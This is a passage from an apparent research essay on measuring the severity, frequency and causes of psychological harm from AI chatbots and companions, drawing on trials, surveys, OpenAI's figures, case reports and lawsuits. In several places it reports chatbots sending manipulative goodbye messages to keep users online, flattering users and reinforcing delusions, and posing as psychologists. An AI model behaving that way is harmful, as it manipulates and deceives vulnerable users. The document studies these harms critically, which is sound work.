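Researchers also disagree about what to measure. *Who's in Charge?* cites a distinction between autonomy as authenticity (pursuing goals that are truly one's own) and autonomy as agency (the capacity to pursue goals effectively). An assistant could increase the shop owner's agency by helping her run a better business while gradually replacing her goals with more conventional ones. The paper also doesn't count every lost skill as disempowerment, since someone who can no longer navigate by the stars can still go where they want with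 GPS.

Other researchers test the AI instead of the person. HumanAgencyBench, a 2025 benchmark, scores assistants on six behaviors, including asking clarifying questions, encouraging users to learn, and leaving important decisions to them. Such a benchmark can show that one model makes decisions for users more readily than another, but not whether users of the better-scoring model still think for themselves a year later. An assistant that hands every decision back to users may also simply annoy them.

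Graders can also mistake polite wording for support for a user's autonomy. Anthropic's researchers had a language model write 3,600 conversations that invited disempowering answers, selected the 360 most likely to produce them, and had a language model judge the replies. Some pairs of replies gave identical advice but received different grades because one reply added a phrase such as "but you know best". Training an assistant to do well on this test might therefore teach it to use more such phrases without making its users more independent.

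None of these three instruments was published with evidence that it tracks changes in autonomy over months of AI use. Researchers could test this by recording people's values and how well they make decisions alone, before they start using an assistant and again six months later, and comparing the results with those of a group that didn't use one. This would show whether users had become worse at deciding without help, or had drifted towards the assistant's opinions without being able to say why. Researchers would still have to judge which changes were losses of autonomy, because people's values can also change without such a loss, for example after a good conversation with a friend.

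## Can these harms be placed on one scale of severity?

Even if researchers could see exactly how six months of using an AI system had changed someone's values and decisions, an assessor would still have to rate how bad the change was on a risk matrix's single severity axis. Burns, broken bones and panic attacks differ a great deal, but the people who have them nearly always notice and want them to stop. Someone who has been manipulated or has lost some autonomy may not notice the harm or want it to stop.

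### Harms that nobody feels

*Technology, Autonomy, and Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) includes concealment in its definition of manipulation. This distinguishes manipulation from persuasion and coercion, whose targets can see what is going on.

Few people think a physical or financial harm has to be felt to count. High blood pressure damages arteries for years without symptoms, and a man whose accountant steals from him is poorer whether or not he checks his balance. If manipulation had to be felt to count as a harm, its severity would be zero in exactly the cases where it worked best. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) lists reduced autonomy and deception as basic harms, alongside reduced emotional well-being.

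So a harm can be severe without being felt, but it is then much harder to rate. A doctor can measure high blood pressure that a patient doesn't feel, and it matters largely because it can lead to a stroke, which the patient does notice. The shop owner who consults an assistant about nearly every decision may never suffer a comparable harm that she notices. If she doesn't, an assessor can rate her loss above zero only by holding that judging for oneself matters even when giving it up has no unpleasant consequences.

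### Preferences that change

Suppose a man talks to a companion chatbot every night and by June prefers it to his friends, an idea that might have appalled him in January. This change is a serious harm by the preferences he held in January, but it may be a gain by the ones he holds in June.

His June preferences are not a safe guide. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster discussed people who, like the fox in the fable, stop wanting what they cannot have. Their contentment is poor evidence that they have lost nothing. But his January preferences shouldn't automatically take priority either, because people who have children or move abroad also come to want different things, and nobody thinks their earlier preferences should override their new ones.

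A common reply is to look at how the preference changed. Susser and colleagues hold that autonomous people act for reasons they can recognise and endorse as their own. An assessor could tell the man that the company wrote the goodbye messages to keep him online, then ask whether he still endorses his new life. Knox and colleagues similarly distinguish first-order from second-order agency. Giving a cigarette to a smoker who wants to quit serves the first but not the second. If the man wishes he went to bed earlier, the chatbot also fails to serve his second-order agency.

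The test gives no clear result if he says he knows about the messages and doesn't mind, because the chatbot may have shaped that answer too, or he may be right about his own life. Researchers could ask people before they start using a companion which changes they would regard as a loss. This would set a standard that the product hasn't influenced, but holding people to it would still be a moral decision.

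### Wrongs that leave nobody worse off

In *Beyond the Harm Principle*, the philosopher Arthur Ripstein (2006) imagines a stranger who enters your home while you are out, naps in your bed and leaves no trace. He has wronged you, although you are no worse off. A failed attempt at manipulation, which Google DeepMind's researchers count as a harm, may also wrong someone without leaving them worse off.

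Rating failed attempts at manipulation on a severity scale has odd results. If each attempt gets a tiny positive score, enough of them will outweigh a suicide. If each is rounded down to zero, a company can make ten million attempts without adding to the total. It seems better to keep these attempts off the scale and limit them directly, much as the law forbids trespass even when it does no damage. A company could require, for example, that its AI system never respond manipulatively when a user says goodbye, whether or not the manipulation works.

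### Benefits from the same use

Knox and colleagues acknowledge that companions may also improve people's moods, autonomy and relationships with other people. They define harm by comparison with two alternatives, a world without the companion and a world with a more responsibly designed one. Suppose a lonely woman's well-being would be 4 out of 10 with no companion, is 6 with her present app, and would be 7 if the app did not make her feel guilty for leaving. Her well-being is two points higher than it would be with no companion, but one point lower than it would be without the guilt-tripping.

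The definition is ambiguous about her case, because "worse off overall" than in "either" world could mean worse than in one of them or worse than in both. The same paper's example of a jealous companion that isolates its user suggests that being worse off than with the better design is enough. Comparison with the better design is more useful for a product team, since comforting conversation doesn't excuse a harmful feature that the comfort doesn't depend on.

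A benefit is a weaker justification for harm when it goes to someone other than the person harmed. If 900 of 1,000 users gain one point of well-being and the other 100 lose five, the average rises by 0.4 points, and a rating based on that average would show no harm. Knox and colleagues do not offset harms to some people with benefits to others. A product assessor could also keep benefits out of the risk level, as review boards do, and weigh them separately.

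Benefits are the easiest of the four difficulties to handle. Unfelt harm and changed preferences require moral judgements before anyone can rate them, and wrongs without loss probably don't belong on the scale.

### Asking people how bad it is

In *A Framework of Severity for Harmful Content Online*, Scheuerman, Jiang and colleagues (2021) interviewed 40 experts, most of them in content moderation or platform policy, and 12 ordinary social media users. Each person sorted 20 kinds of harmful content from most to least severe and explained the order.

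The researchers identified four types of harm (physical, emotional, relational and financial) and eight dimensions that affect severity. The dimensions include the victim's vulnerability and agency, the number of people involved, and how urgently someone must act. Participants broadly agreed on how each dimension raises or lowers severity, except on whether harm is worse in public or in private. The researchers did not calculate how closely the participants' rankings agreed.

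Some of the explanations suggest a problem with rating dependence this way. Many participants considered a harm less severe if the person had chosen the activity. One expert ranked hard drug sales near the bottom, reasoning that buyers know what they are doing, while a woman who belonged to groups for mothers of addicts ranked them as highly severe. Ordinary users also tended to rate content promoting self-injury and eating disorders as less severe than industry experts did. People who had never seen anyone struggle to quit a companion app would probably rate dependence on one leniently too, since users download it voluntarily.

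Another expert placed physical harm above emotional harm because it is "most measurable and proximate". That is a reason to be more confident about physical harm, but not to think it is worse. *Harmful YouTube Video Detection* (2024) notes that this framework rests on what users perceive as harmful, so it can miss harms that people do not perceive.

Jiang, Scheuerman and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding international perceptions of the severity of harmful content online*, surveyed 1,696 Facebook users in eight countries about the severity of 66 types of content, showing each person a random half. For each type, people said how much they would fine whoever posted it and how much Facebook should spend on removing it immediately. They could name any sum. They also rated how upsetting the content was on a five-point scale.

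In every country, severity measured in money rose roughly exponentially through the ranking, by 1.5% to 3.1% per place. In the US, images of child exploitation were almost 15 times as severe as clickbait when measured in money, but only 1.88 times as severe on the five-step scale. Treating the five steps as amounts would therefore badly understate the worst harms, as happens with the labels on a risk matrix.

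The figure of 15 is not a true ratio either. To compare people and currencies, Jiang and colleagues rescaled each person's answers so that the lowest became 0 and the highest 550,000. Someone whose fines ran from $500 to $1,000 would appear to consider the mildest content harmless. Rescaling makes the ratios larger, but the general finding that the worst harms are far apart is plausible.

Countries' rankings correlated moderately to highly, from 0.63 (Egypt and Vietnam) to 0.89 (India and the Philippines). Countries agreed most about the top and bottom of the list. In the middle, 18 types of content differed in rank by at least 33 places between some pair of countries, including depictions of self-injury (45 places) and the promotion of eating disorders (38). These rankings are national averages, so two individuals could disagree much more. Dependence on a chatbot would very likely fall in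 the middle too.

### Fractions of a healthy year

Health researchers have a more developed way of putting unlike conditions on one scale. The Global Burden of Disease study gives each condition a *disability weight* between 0, for no loss of health, and 1, for a state equivalent to death. The loss is then

healthy years lost = number of people × weight × years with the condition.

*Updated trends in the global prevalence and burden of mental disorders, 1990–2023* (2026) explains how the weights were derived. Members of the public in nine countries, and others online, read pairs of descriptions of people with different health conditions, each at most 35 words long, and judged which person was healthier. A statistical model used these choices to place two conditions far apart if nearly everyone picked the same person, and close together if opinion split evenly. Answers to further questions,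 which compared programmes that save lives with programmes that prevent illness, were used to put these distances on a scale from 0 to 1.

Sweeny, Reavley and colleagues (2026), in *The economic case for increased investment in the treatment of adolescents*, list the weights for depression and anxiety from the study's 2021 round:

| Condition | Weight | Description, shortened |
|---|---|---|
| Mild anxiety | 0.030 | Slight trouble concentrating and sleeping; manages daily activities |
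| Moderate anxiety | 0.133 | Tires easily; finds daily activities difficult |
| Mild depression | 0.145 | Persistent sadness; functions with extra effort |
| Moderate depression | 0.396 | Constant sadness; some difficulty in daily life; sometimes thinks of self-harm |
| Severe anxiety | 0.523 | Constantly very anxious; no pleasure in life; thinks about suicide |
| Severe depression | 0.658 | Cannot function in daily life; wants to harm or kill themselves |

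Six months of severe depression therefore equals the loss of about a third of a healthy year. An assessor can multiply and add these numbers, unlike the labels on a risk matrix. By this measure, mental disorders caused the loss of 171 million healthy years worldwide in 2023. The total excludes suicides, which the study counts as injuries, so an assessor who used only the weights for depression would leave out the worst outcome.

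The weights are less universal than their three-decimal precision suggests. *How do Japanese rate the severity of different diseases and injuries?* reports a survey of 37,318 people in Japan that closely followed the global study's method. The order of conditions was similar, but 55 of 226 weights differed from the global study's 2013 values by more than a factor of two. The global researchers had concluded that such judgements are broadly similar everywhere, but *Assessing disability weights based on the responses of 30,660 people*, a study of four European countries, reports that others have debated this conclusion.

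These weights are a reasonable start for rating an AI system that leaves people depressed or anxious, but they are almost useless for the shop owner. Her description might read: "Lets a chatbot make most everyday decisions and rarely questions them. Feels well and copes with daily life." If asked who is healthier, most people would presumably see nothing wrong with her, so her weight would be close to zero. Researchers could instead ask whose life is going better, but the answers would not be on the same scale as the weight for depression.

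### Weighing gambling

There is no established severity weight for dependence on a chatbot, but researchers in Australia have estimated weights for gambling problems, which raise several of the same difficulties. *A framework for indirect elicitation of the public health impact of gambling* (Browne, Rawat and colleagues, 2020) reviews the first attempts. Researchers wrote neutral descriptions of gamblers' lives, based on reports from gamblers in different risk categories. The categories come from the Problem Gambling Severity Index, which has nine questions and is scored from 0 to 27. Experts and members of the public compared the descriptions with other health conditions and said how much life they would give up to avoid each one. If someone considers 8.6 years in full health as good as 10 years with the problem, the implied weight is 0.14.

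That was the weight for "low-risk" gamblers, who score only 1 or 2. The weight was 0.29 for moderate-risk gamblers and 0.46 for problem gamblers. Experts and the public broadly agreed, which is encouraging, but they judged the same descriptions and could share the same mistakes. Mild depression has almost the same weight as a gambling score of 1 or 2, and it is hard to believe that such a score is as bad.

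Critics raised objections that would apply equally to companions. Gamblers enjoy gambling, and the weights ignored this. Some of the reported harms, such as having less in savings, might simply be the price of a hobby. People may blame gambling for troubles with other causes, and many problem gamblers also drink heavily or are depressed. Adding up the weights for overlapping conditions can even give an absurd result: problem gambling (0.46) plus severe alcohol use disorder (0.57) makes 1.03, which is worse than death. Researchers therefore multiply what is left of the person's health:

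1 − (1 − 0.46) × (1 − 0.57) = 0.77.

In *Benchmarking gambling screens to health-state utility*, Browne, Russell and colleagues (2022) estimated the severity of gambling problems indirectly, without asking anyone to judge it. They had 2,603 Australian gamblers complete a general health questionnaire scored on a scale where 1 is full health and 0 is equivalent to death. They then compared people with and without gambling problems, weighting the groups to have similar backgrounds and adjusting for drinking, smoking, drug use and mental illness, and used the remaining difference in health scores as the severity weight.

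| Category | Weight from judging descriptions | Weight from gamblers' own health |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 0.14 | 0.005 (not statistically significant) |
| Moderate risk | 0.29 | 0.051 |
| Problem gambler | 0.46 | 0.099 |

Both methods give the same order, but their weights differ by a factor of 4.6 to 28. The 2022 paper warns against comparing them directly. People who read a description may overstate the harm because they compare it with perfect health, which few gamblers would have anyway, and because they may have a lurid picture of problem gambling. The health questionnaire understates the harm, since it covers matters such as physical pain that gambling hardly affects. Adjusting for depression could also remove harm that gambling caused, although without the adjustments the weight for problem gamblers rose only to 0.137.

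An assessor who needs a total has to choose between the indirect and direct weights, which give very different results. In Browne and colleagues' calculation for the state of Victoria, the three categories contain 9.7%, 3.5% and 1.1% of adults. The indirect weights give a loss of about 19,700 healthy years annually, with low-risk gamblers accounting for 15%. The same arithmetic with the direct weights gives about 171,000 years, with low-risk gamblers accounting for 47%. *Is there a health inequality in gambling related harms?*, a systematic review, also found conflicting results on how much of the harm falls on people at lower risk.

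Researchers could run a similar study of AI companions by giving heavy and light users a dependence questionnaire and a general health questionnaire, then comparing the two groups. The study would pick up lost sleep and low mood. The contented man would probably report good health, which would lower the weight for everyone with his dependence score.

### Small weights and large numbers

Diffuse harm makes the uncertainty worse, because small weights are the hardest to estimate and apply to the most people. In a hypothetical case, an AI product leaves 1,000 users with a severe harm, weighted at 0.6, and another 100,000 with a mild harm, weighted at 0.01, each for half a year.

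| Group | Calculation | Healthy years lost |
|---|---|---|
| Severe harm | 1,000 × 0.6 × 0.5 | 300 |
| Mild harm | 100,000 × 0.01 × 0.5 | 500 |
| Mild harm, with half the weight | 100,000 × 0.005 × 0.5 | 250 |

The company should deal with the mild harm first if its weight is 0.01, but with the severe harm first if the mild harm's weight is 0.005. The order changes at 0.006, and no survey of the public is precise enough to reliably distinguish 0.005 from 0.01. In the Japanese study, the smallest weight, for mild anaemia, was 0.004, with an uncertainty interval from 0.001 to 0.009. Across that range, people in this example would lose from 50 to 450 healthy years to the mild harm.

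A second objection, which better data would not remove, is that small harms to many people perhaps shouldn't outweigh a grave harm to a few. *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), by the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, describes a technician trapped under equipment at a television station and receiving painful electric shocks. Rescuing him means interrupting a World Cup match that a great many people are watching. Scanlon thinks the station must rescue him however large the audience is. Anyone who agrees will not want to add up healthy years without limit, but never adding small harms would leave diffuse harm out of the assessment altogether.

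### Scale, scope and remedy

Human-rights guidance offers a way to judge severity without a single total. Under the United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011), companies judge the severity of an impact by how grave it is (scale), how many people it affects (scope), and whether those people can be restored to a position at least equivalent to the one they were in before (remediability).

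The approach handles some of the difficulties above better. A person can lose a right without feeling the loss, and an interference with freedom of thought can count even if it leaves no measurable damage. Under the principles, the good a company does does not offset a failure to respect rights elsewhere, so pleasure for most users would not cancel harm to a few. The approach also considers whether a harm can be remedied, which disability weights leave out. Two months of anxiety and two months of isolation could count as losing the same fraction of a healthy year, but the isolated person may not get their friends back afterwards.

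| Case | Disability weight | Scale | Scope | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A suicide | Counted as years of life lost | Gravest | One person, and those close to them | None |
| Contented users who have dropped their friends | Near 0 | Disputed | 200 in the earlier example | Harder as time passes |
| Goodbye messages that fail to keep anyone online | 0 | Disputed | Possibly millions | The company can stop sending them |

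The two disputed entries show a weakness in the criteria. Assessors must judge gravity for themselves, so people who disagree about whether the contented man has lost anything will still disagree. There is also no formula for combining the three criteria, so a company could stress whichever one suited it.

However, the principles treat severity as relative to the company's other impacts, so it need not be an absolute quantity. A company that cannot address every impact at once should begin with the most severe and those that delay would make impossible to remedy. The 200 isolated users therefore take priority over the failed goodbye messages, because a friend may still answer a call after six months of silence but may not after three years.

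## How often do these harms occur, and does AI use cause them?

The figure of 200 isolated users comes from an invented case. To get a real figure, a company would have to decide whether to count conversations, people or years. It would then have to find the users who had withdrawn from their friends and work out how many would have done so without a chatbot.

### Rare per conversation, common per year

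Suppose a chatbot harm has a chance of 1 in 100,000 in any one conversation, each user has 300 conversations a year, and the product has a million users. If every conversation carries the same risk, the chance that a given user comes to harm at least once in the year is

1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^300 ≈ 0.003.

| Unit | Likelihood |
|---|---|
| One conversation | 0.001% |
| One user for a year | About 0.3% |
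| A million users for a year | About 3,000 people harmed |

On the kettle's likelihood scale, the first figure is on the border between levels 2 and 3, and the second is at level 5, the highest. The right unit depends on the harm. A rate per conversation makes sense for cruel replies, since each happens in a single conversation, but dependence develops over more than one conversation, so its rate has to refer to a person and a period.

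The formula also assumes that earlier conversations don't affect the risk of the next one. That assumption fails when harm builds with use. Suppose the risk is zero for a user's first 200 conversations and 3 in 100,000 for each one after that. The first-year average is still 1 in 100,000, and about 3,000 people still come to harm, but a one-month test of new users would detect no harm. If everyone kept using the product, the second year would bring about 9,000 cases, because every conversation would carry the higher risk.

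Risk may also be concentrated in a small group. If 1% of users face a risk of 1 in 1,000 per conversation and the rest face none, the average is again 1 in 100,000. About 26% of the vulnerable group, or 2,600 people, would be harmed within the year and no one else would be, so the 0.3% figure wouldn't match any user's actual risk.

The risk from real chatbots may not be constant. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* describes strengthening safeguards so that they remain reliable in long conversations. The company was also researching how to make them work across several chats, so that someone who expresses suicidal intent in one still gets a suitable reply in the next. A harm rate measured in short, separate conversations could therefore be too low for the people who talk to a chatbot most.

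Exposure to chatbots is widespread. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) cites a 2026 Pew survey in which around 50% of American adults and 64% of teenagers reported using chatbots.

### OpenAI's weekly figures

Companies hold the conversations, so they can count things that outside researchers cannot. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), published that October, estimated how many people showed signs of trouble among those who used ChatGPT in a given week:

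| Sign | Share of weekly users | Per 100 million weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 70,000 | 0.01% |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 150,000 | 0.05% (includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts) |
| Potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 150,000 | 0.03% |

Researchers at Stanford University estimate that the second row covers more than a million people a week. One person can show several signs, so adding the rows would count some people more than once.

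A weekly share doesn't convert easily into a yearly one. If the same 0.15% of users show suicidal intent every week, the yearly share is also 0.15%. If different people show it each week, the yearly share is 52 times as high, or 7.8%. OpenAI's post gives no yearly figure. The first case calls for intensive help for a small group, and the second for better replies to a much larger one.

The detection method adds more uncertainty. OpenAI explains that it has to tolerate some false positives to find a useful share of the real cases, as with tests for rare diseases. It didn't publish error rates with these estimates, but a hypothetical example shows how much errors could matter. Suppose 0.05% of users are suicidal, and the system finds 90% of them while wrongly flagging 0.1% of everyone else. It would flag about 0.145% of users, close to the published figure, and more than two-thirds of the flagged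 users would be false positives. The system could also miss people who hide their intentions, which would make the published figure too low.

Definitions matter at least as much. Nguyen and colleagues found overreliance behaviours in 63.2% of companion histories, more than 400 times OpenAI's share for heightened attachment, but they counted behaviours as ordinary as confiding in the AI. OpenAI looked for signs such as an exclusive attachment that came at the expense of someone's relationships or obligations. Anthropic's disempowerment rates, from December 2025, can't be compared with OpenAI's figures either, because they count conversations instead of users.

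None of this shows that ChatGPT made anyone suicidal or psychotic. OpenAI points out that mental health symptoms exist in every society, so a large enough group of users will include people who have them. Some people may turn to ChatGPT because they are already suicidal. Emotional attachment to ChatGPT is different because it requires using ChatGPT, but it isn't always harmful.

OpenAI also reported that an update to its GPT-5 model reduced unsatisfactory replies by about 65% in conversations about suicide or severe mental illness, and by about 80% in those involving emotional reliance. It gave no starting rate for ordinary traffic. A 65% reduction would leave 3.5% of replies unsatisfactory if the starting rate was 10%, or 0.35% if it was 1%. On a set of difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, acceptable replies rose from 77% to 91%, but OpenAI had chosen those conversations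 because models were likely to fail.

To estimate the likelihood of harm, an assessor would need to know how many users are in crisis, how often they get a poor reply, and how often a poor reply makes things worse. OpenAI's post estimates the first and gives a relative change in the second, but doesn't estimate the third.

### Four weeks with ChatGPT

A randomised trial assigns people to different versions of a chatbot by chance, so lonely people should be spread evenly across the groups. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI in which 981 adults were asked to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Fang's remarks about loneliness and time spent with a chatbot, quoted earlier, were about this trial.

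The researchers randomly assigned each person to type, to talk to a neutral voice, or to talk to a more expressive and engaging one. They also randomly assigned the kind of conversation. Some people chose their own topics, some got a personal prompt each day, such as reflecting on what they were most grateful for, and others got impersonal prompts, such as how history had shaped modern technology.

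Over the four weeks, participants became slightly less lonely but socialised slightly less with other people. The trial had no group without a chatbot, and Fang and colleagues acknowledge that holidays or the season could explain both changes. The trial therefore can't show whether using ChatGPT is better or worse for people than not using it.

The comparisons within the trial are more informative. The numbers below are regression coefficients, which estimate how an outcome changes with one factor when the others in the analysis stay the same. A plus sign means more loneliness, dependence or problematic use.

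| Comparison | Assigned by chance? | Loneliness | Emotional dependence | Problematic use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More time per day | No | +0.03 | +0.10 | +0.04 |
| Neutral voice instead of text | Yes | −0.04 | −0.07 | −0.03 |
| Engaging voice instead of text | Yes | −0.03 | −0.11 | −0.04 |
| Personal instead of free topics | Yes | +0.03 | −0.06 | −0.03 |

The first row is the most worrying, and people who spent longer with ChatGPT also socialised less. But participants chose how long to talk beyond the requested five minutes. They averaged 5.3 minutes a day, with individual averages ranging from 1 to almost 28. Fang and colleagues adjusted for how lonely each person was at the start, which helps but can't account for what happened later. Someone whose relationship ended in the second week might be lonelier by the fourth and have talked to ChatGPT more as a result.

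Even the voice results don't rest entirely on random assignment, because the analysis compares people who spent the same amount of time. People talked for longer with the engaging voice (6.2 minutes a day) than they typed (4.4 minutes). Six minutes a day was therefore typical for people who talked but above average for people who typed, so people matched on time may have differed in other ways. The apparent advantages of voice also shrank among people who used it for longer.

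Dependence rose more with daily use among people given impersonal prompts than among those who chose their own topics. A company therefore can't assume that dependence is a problem only for products that offer friendship. The trial could have missed some early changes because the researchers first measured dependence after a week of use, when the average was 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5. The published averages don't show how many people became seriously dependent.

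### Trials of relationship-seeking AI

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, tested the effects of designing an AI to seek a relationship with its user. Such an AI jokes, shows simulated emotion, talks about itself and acts as if it cares about the user. The researchers found a pattern of internal activity in the model Llama 3.1 that produced this behaviour, and added or subtracted it in measured amounts, like doses in a drug trial, to create five versions of the model, from cold and formal at −1 to very warm at +1.

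The main trial randomly assigned 2,028 UK adults to talk with one of these versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. It also randomized whether they discussed emotional matters or UK politics, and whether the model could use their earlier chats. In a second trial, 1,506 different people had one conversation and answered questions a month later. Almost nine in ten participants completed each trial.

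The table compares the warm versions with the cold ones in the main trial, on scales from 0 to 100:

| Outcome | Average difference | Change over the month |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the AI was | +7.4 | The gap shrank from 11 points to 4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (not statistically significant) | Stable |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 | Rose for everyone, faster with warm versions |
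| Feeling understood and connected | +10.3 | Fell for everyone, faster with warm versions |

The warm versions also made people slightly more reliant on the AI and more comfortable telling it personal things. People enjoyed the warm AI less over time but grew more attached to it. Kirk and colleagues interpret this as a gap between "liking" and "wanting", which researchers also see in addiction. After four weeks, Kirk and colleagues found no discernible benefit to participants' psychosocial health.

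This is good evidence that a design choice can cause attachment, because the warm versions were randomly assigned. It is weaker evidence of dependence, because the increase in sadness came mainly in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access, and people are often sad when something pleasant ends.

Moderately warm versions were the most appealing and produced the most attachment, while very warm ones put people off. Kirk and colleagues also rated 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 and found that models became more relationship-seeking over that period. The typical 2025 model corresponded to a setting of 0.28, which is on the warm side. Letting the model remember earlier chats made no difference to its appeal.

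People who discussed emotional subjects relied on the AI more than those who discussed politics, by 7 points in the first week and 10 in the fourth, although they rated it less helpful overall. A risk assessment of an assistant would need to consider what people use it for as well as how warm it is. In the survey before the trial, 33% of participants had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, 8% weekly and 4% daily. Most of this use involved general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT.

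Both of these were too small to measure rare harms, like the 300-person trial imagined earlier. If all 2,028 people in the main trial by Kirk and colleagues had completed 21 sessions, they would have had about 42,600 conversations. At the invented rate of 1 in 100,000 conversations, the expected number of cases is 0.4, so the researchers would probably have seen none. The same rate would harm 3,000 people a year in a product with a million regular users.

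Some studies find benefits. Fang and colleagues cite earlier work in which chatbots reduced loneliness, even over short periods. De Freitas and colleagues, whose audit found many manipulative goodbyes, also published a 2025 paper called *AI companions reduce loneliness*. These results may be compatible with the lack of benefit after a month, since a conversation can make someone feel better that evening without making them less lonely in general. Four weeks is also too short to show effects like those on the man who dropped his friends over six months.

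### Lonely people and their companions

Surveys can cover people who have used companions for much longer, but those people chose to use them. In *The Rise of AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,131 chatbot users, mainly about simulated characters on Character.AI, and analysed 4,363 chat sessions that 244 of them donated. People with smaller social networks were more likely to use chatbots for companionship. People who used chatbots this way reported lower well-being, particularly if they used them intensively, disclosed a lot about themselves and had little support from other people.

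It would be easy to conclude that companions make people unhappy. But unhappy people may be more likely to seek companions, which is called reverse causation. Suppose 200 people in a town of 1,000 are lonely. Half of the lonely people start using a companion, as do a tenth of the others, and it has no effect on anyone:

| | Companion users | Non-users |
|---|---|---|
| Lonely | 100 | 100 |
| Not lonely | 80 | 720 |
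| Share who are lonely | 56% | 12% |

Users are now more than four times as likely to be lonely as non-users. If the companion made 20 lonely users no longer lonely, 44% of users would still be lonely, so a survey could make a helpful product look harmful.

The link with intensive use is slightly better evidence of harm, because a real effect would probably grow with use. However, the loneliest people might also use companions the most. A supplement to *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being*, apparently the journal version of the same study, describes the seven questions used to measure intensity. They cover time per day and daily routine, but also whether users would be sorry if the chatbots disappeared. Someone can therefore get a higher "intensity" score by being more attached, without spending any longer online.

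The people who donated their chats were also unusual in that they tended to have lower well-being and to disclose more than those who kept their chats private. The supplement's text describes donors as heavier chatbot users than non-donors, but its table shows them as lighter users. The researchers adjusted for some differences between the groups, but this contradiction makes it harder to judge how well the donated chats represent heavy users.

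Similar caution applies to children. SmarterArticles' *A Million Crisis Chats Weekly* (2026) describes a survey by the psychologist Mitch Prinstein of more than 2,000 middle schoolers in one US state. Roughly two to four in every classroom said they would rather interact with an AI than with another child. This preference is not yet a harm, though it could be an early sign of withdrawal. These children may also have already found other children difficult before they used AI.

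Researchers can partly separate cause from effect by following people from before they start using a companion. If loneliness increases only afterwards, it is less likely to be the reason they started. Something else, such as a divorce or a move to a new city, could still cause both the loneliness and the companion use. In written answers to US senators, Prinstein (2025) gave the highest priority to studies that follow children and adolescents over many years, and called them the only way to understand cumulative effects. His examples of outcomes were social competence and rates of anxiety, depression and loneliness in adulthood.

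### What cases and lawsuits can establish

Much of what is known about severe harms comes from individual cases, because such harms are too rare for these trials and too extreme for most surveys. Researchers at King's College London, working with the founder of the Human Line Project, a support organisation, collected 185 reports for *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026). The Stanford researchers analysed the chat logs of 19 people who said chatbots had harmed them psychologically.

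A detailed case can show how a harm might develop. Researchers can use chat logs to check whether a false belief came first from the user or the chatbot, and how the chatbot responded to it. Tech Policy Press' *We Need to Know More About How AI Is Affecting Mental Health* quotes a paper that compares the chatbot to a "flywheel" that keeps a delusion going, even if the person started it. Etienne Brisson, founder of the Human Line Project, became interested in the issue after his uncle, who had otherwise been stable, became convinced that ChatGPT was sentient and began cutting off his family. A case like that makes it reasonable to list delusions as a possible harm. It is stronger evidence that AI use caused the delusion if the person had no earlier symptoms and recovered after stopping, though something else may still have triggered the episode.

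Case reports can't show how often these harms occur, because nobody knows how many cases went unreported. For example, 185 reports would imply 1,850 cases if one affected person in ten had come forward, but 185,000 if only one in 1,000 had. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) acknowledges that its researchers had to ask for self-reported cases through channels with limited reach. Adding the totals from the Stanford and King's College papers might also count some people twice, because the Stanford research relied partly on logs from the Human Line Project, whose founder is an author of the King's College paper.

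The same chat-log study recommends that companies share anonymised data on harmful events with independent researchers, including borderline cases in which a worrying pattern of use didn't lead to reported harm. Those cases help test whether AI use causes the harm. If one person becomes delusional after a certain kind of conversation, but thousands of others have the same kind of conversation and remain well, the conversation alone probably isn't enough to cause the delusion.

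Lawsuits provide other evidence, but they are even more selective. In August, The Conversation (2025) reported the first wrongful-death suit against OpenAI, from the parents of a teenager who had discussed suicide methods with ChatGPT for several months. By November 2025, the Associated Press was reporting seven lawsuits that blamed ChatGPT for suicides and delusions. Courts can order companies to hand over chat logs and internal documents that researchers would never see. But a lawsuit usually requires a grave injury and a family that knows about the chatbot and is willing to sue.

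A legal complaint gives only one side's account. If a case goes to trial, a civil court generally decides whether the product more likely than not contributed to one person's injury, and a settlement may leave even that undecided. Regulators can still reasonably act on such cases before anyone knows how common the harm is. The Star's *Human therapists prepare for battle against AI pretenders* (2025) reports that the head of the American Psychological Association cited two such cases to the Federal Trade Commission, both involving teenagers who had consulted supposed psychologists on Character.AI. Two cases are enough reason to ask why a chatbot was presenting itself as a psychologist.

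A panel convened by the National Academy of Medicine reached a similar view of the evidence as a whole. One heading in the Academy's *AI Chatbots For Mental Health* reads "Chatbots are Likely Harming People, But We Can’t Measure How Much". The panel also saw a benefit in how ChatGPT and Gemini respond quickly to disclosures of distress and point people to reliable help. After tens of thousands of tests on commercial chatbots, the Stanford researchers concluded that chatbots do not reliably respond appropriately to people in crisis. Both findings could be right, because recognising an open disclosure and giving a helpline number is easier than noticing a hint.

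### A paper and a research agenda

In October 2026, Harrison Dupré (2026) reported that *Tool or Companion?* (Maurich Novelli, Shergill and Teixeira, 2026), a paper in *JMIR Mental Health*, linked extensive chatbot use to "severe negative outcomes", including suicidal acts. The headline of the report, *The AI Chatbots That Tech Companies Are Aggressively Pushing to Billions*, continues "Appear to Be Causing Serious Psychological Harms".

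The paper draws on existing research to explain how harm could arise. Companies train models to give replies that people find warm and empathic, which encourages flattery and agreement. A user who hears their beliefs confirmed then confides more, and the cycle may strengthen a delusion or deepen distress. The paper also accepts that chatbots may reduce loneliness and improve mood in the short term. Its argument makes a causal link more plausible, but it doesn't provide a new measurement of how often chatbots cause severe harm, although a reader of the headline might assume it does.

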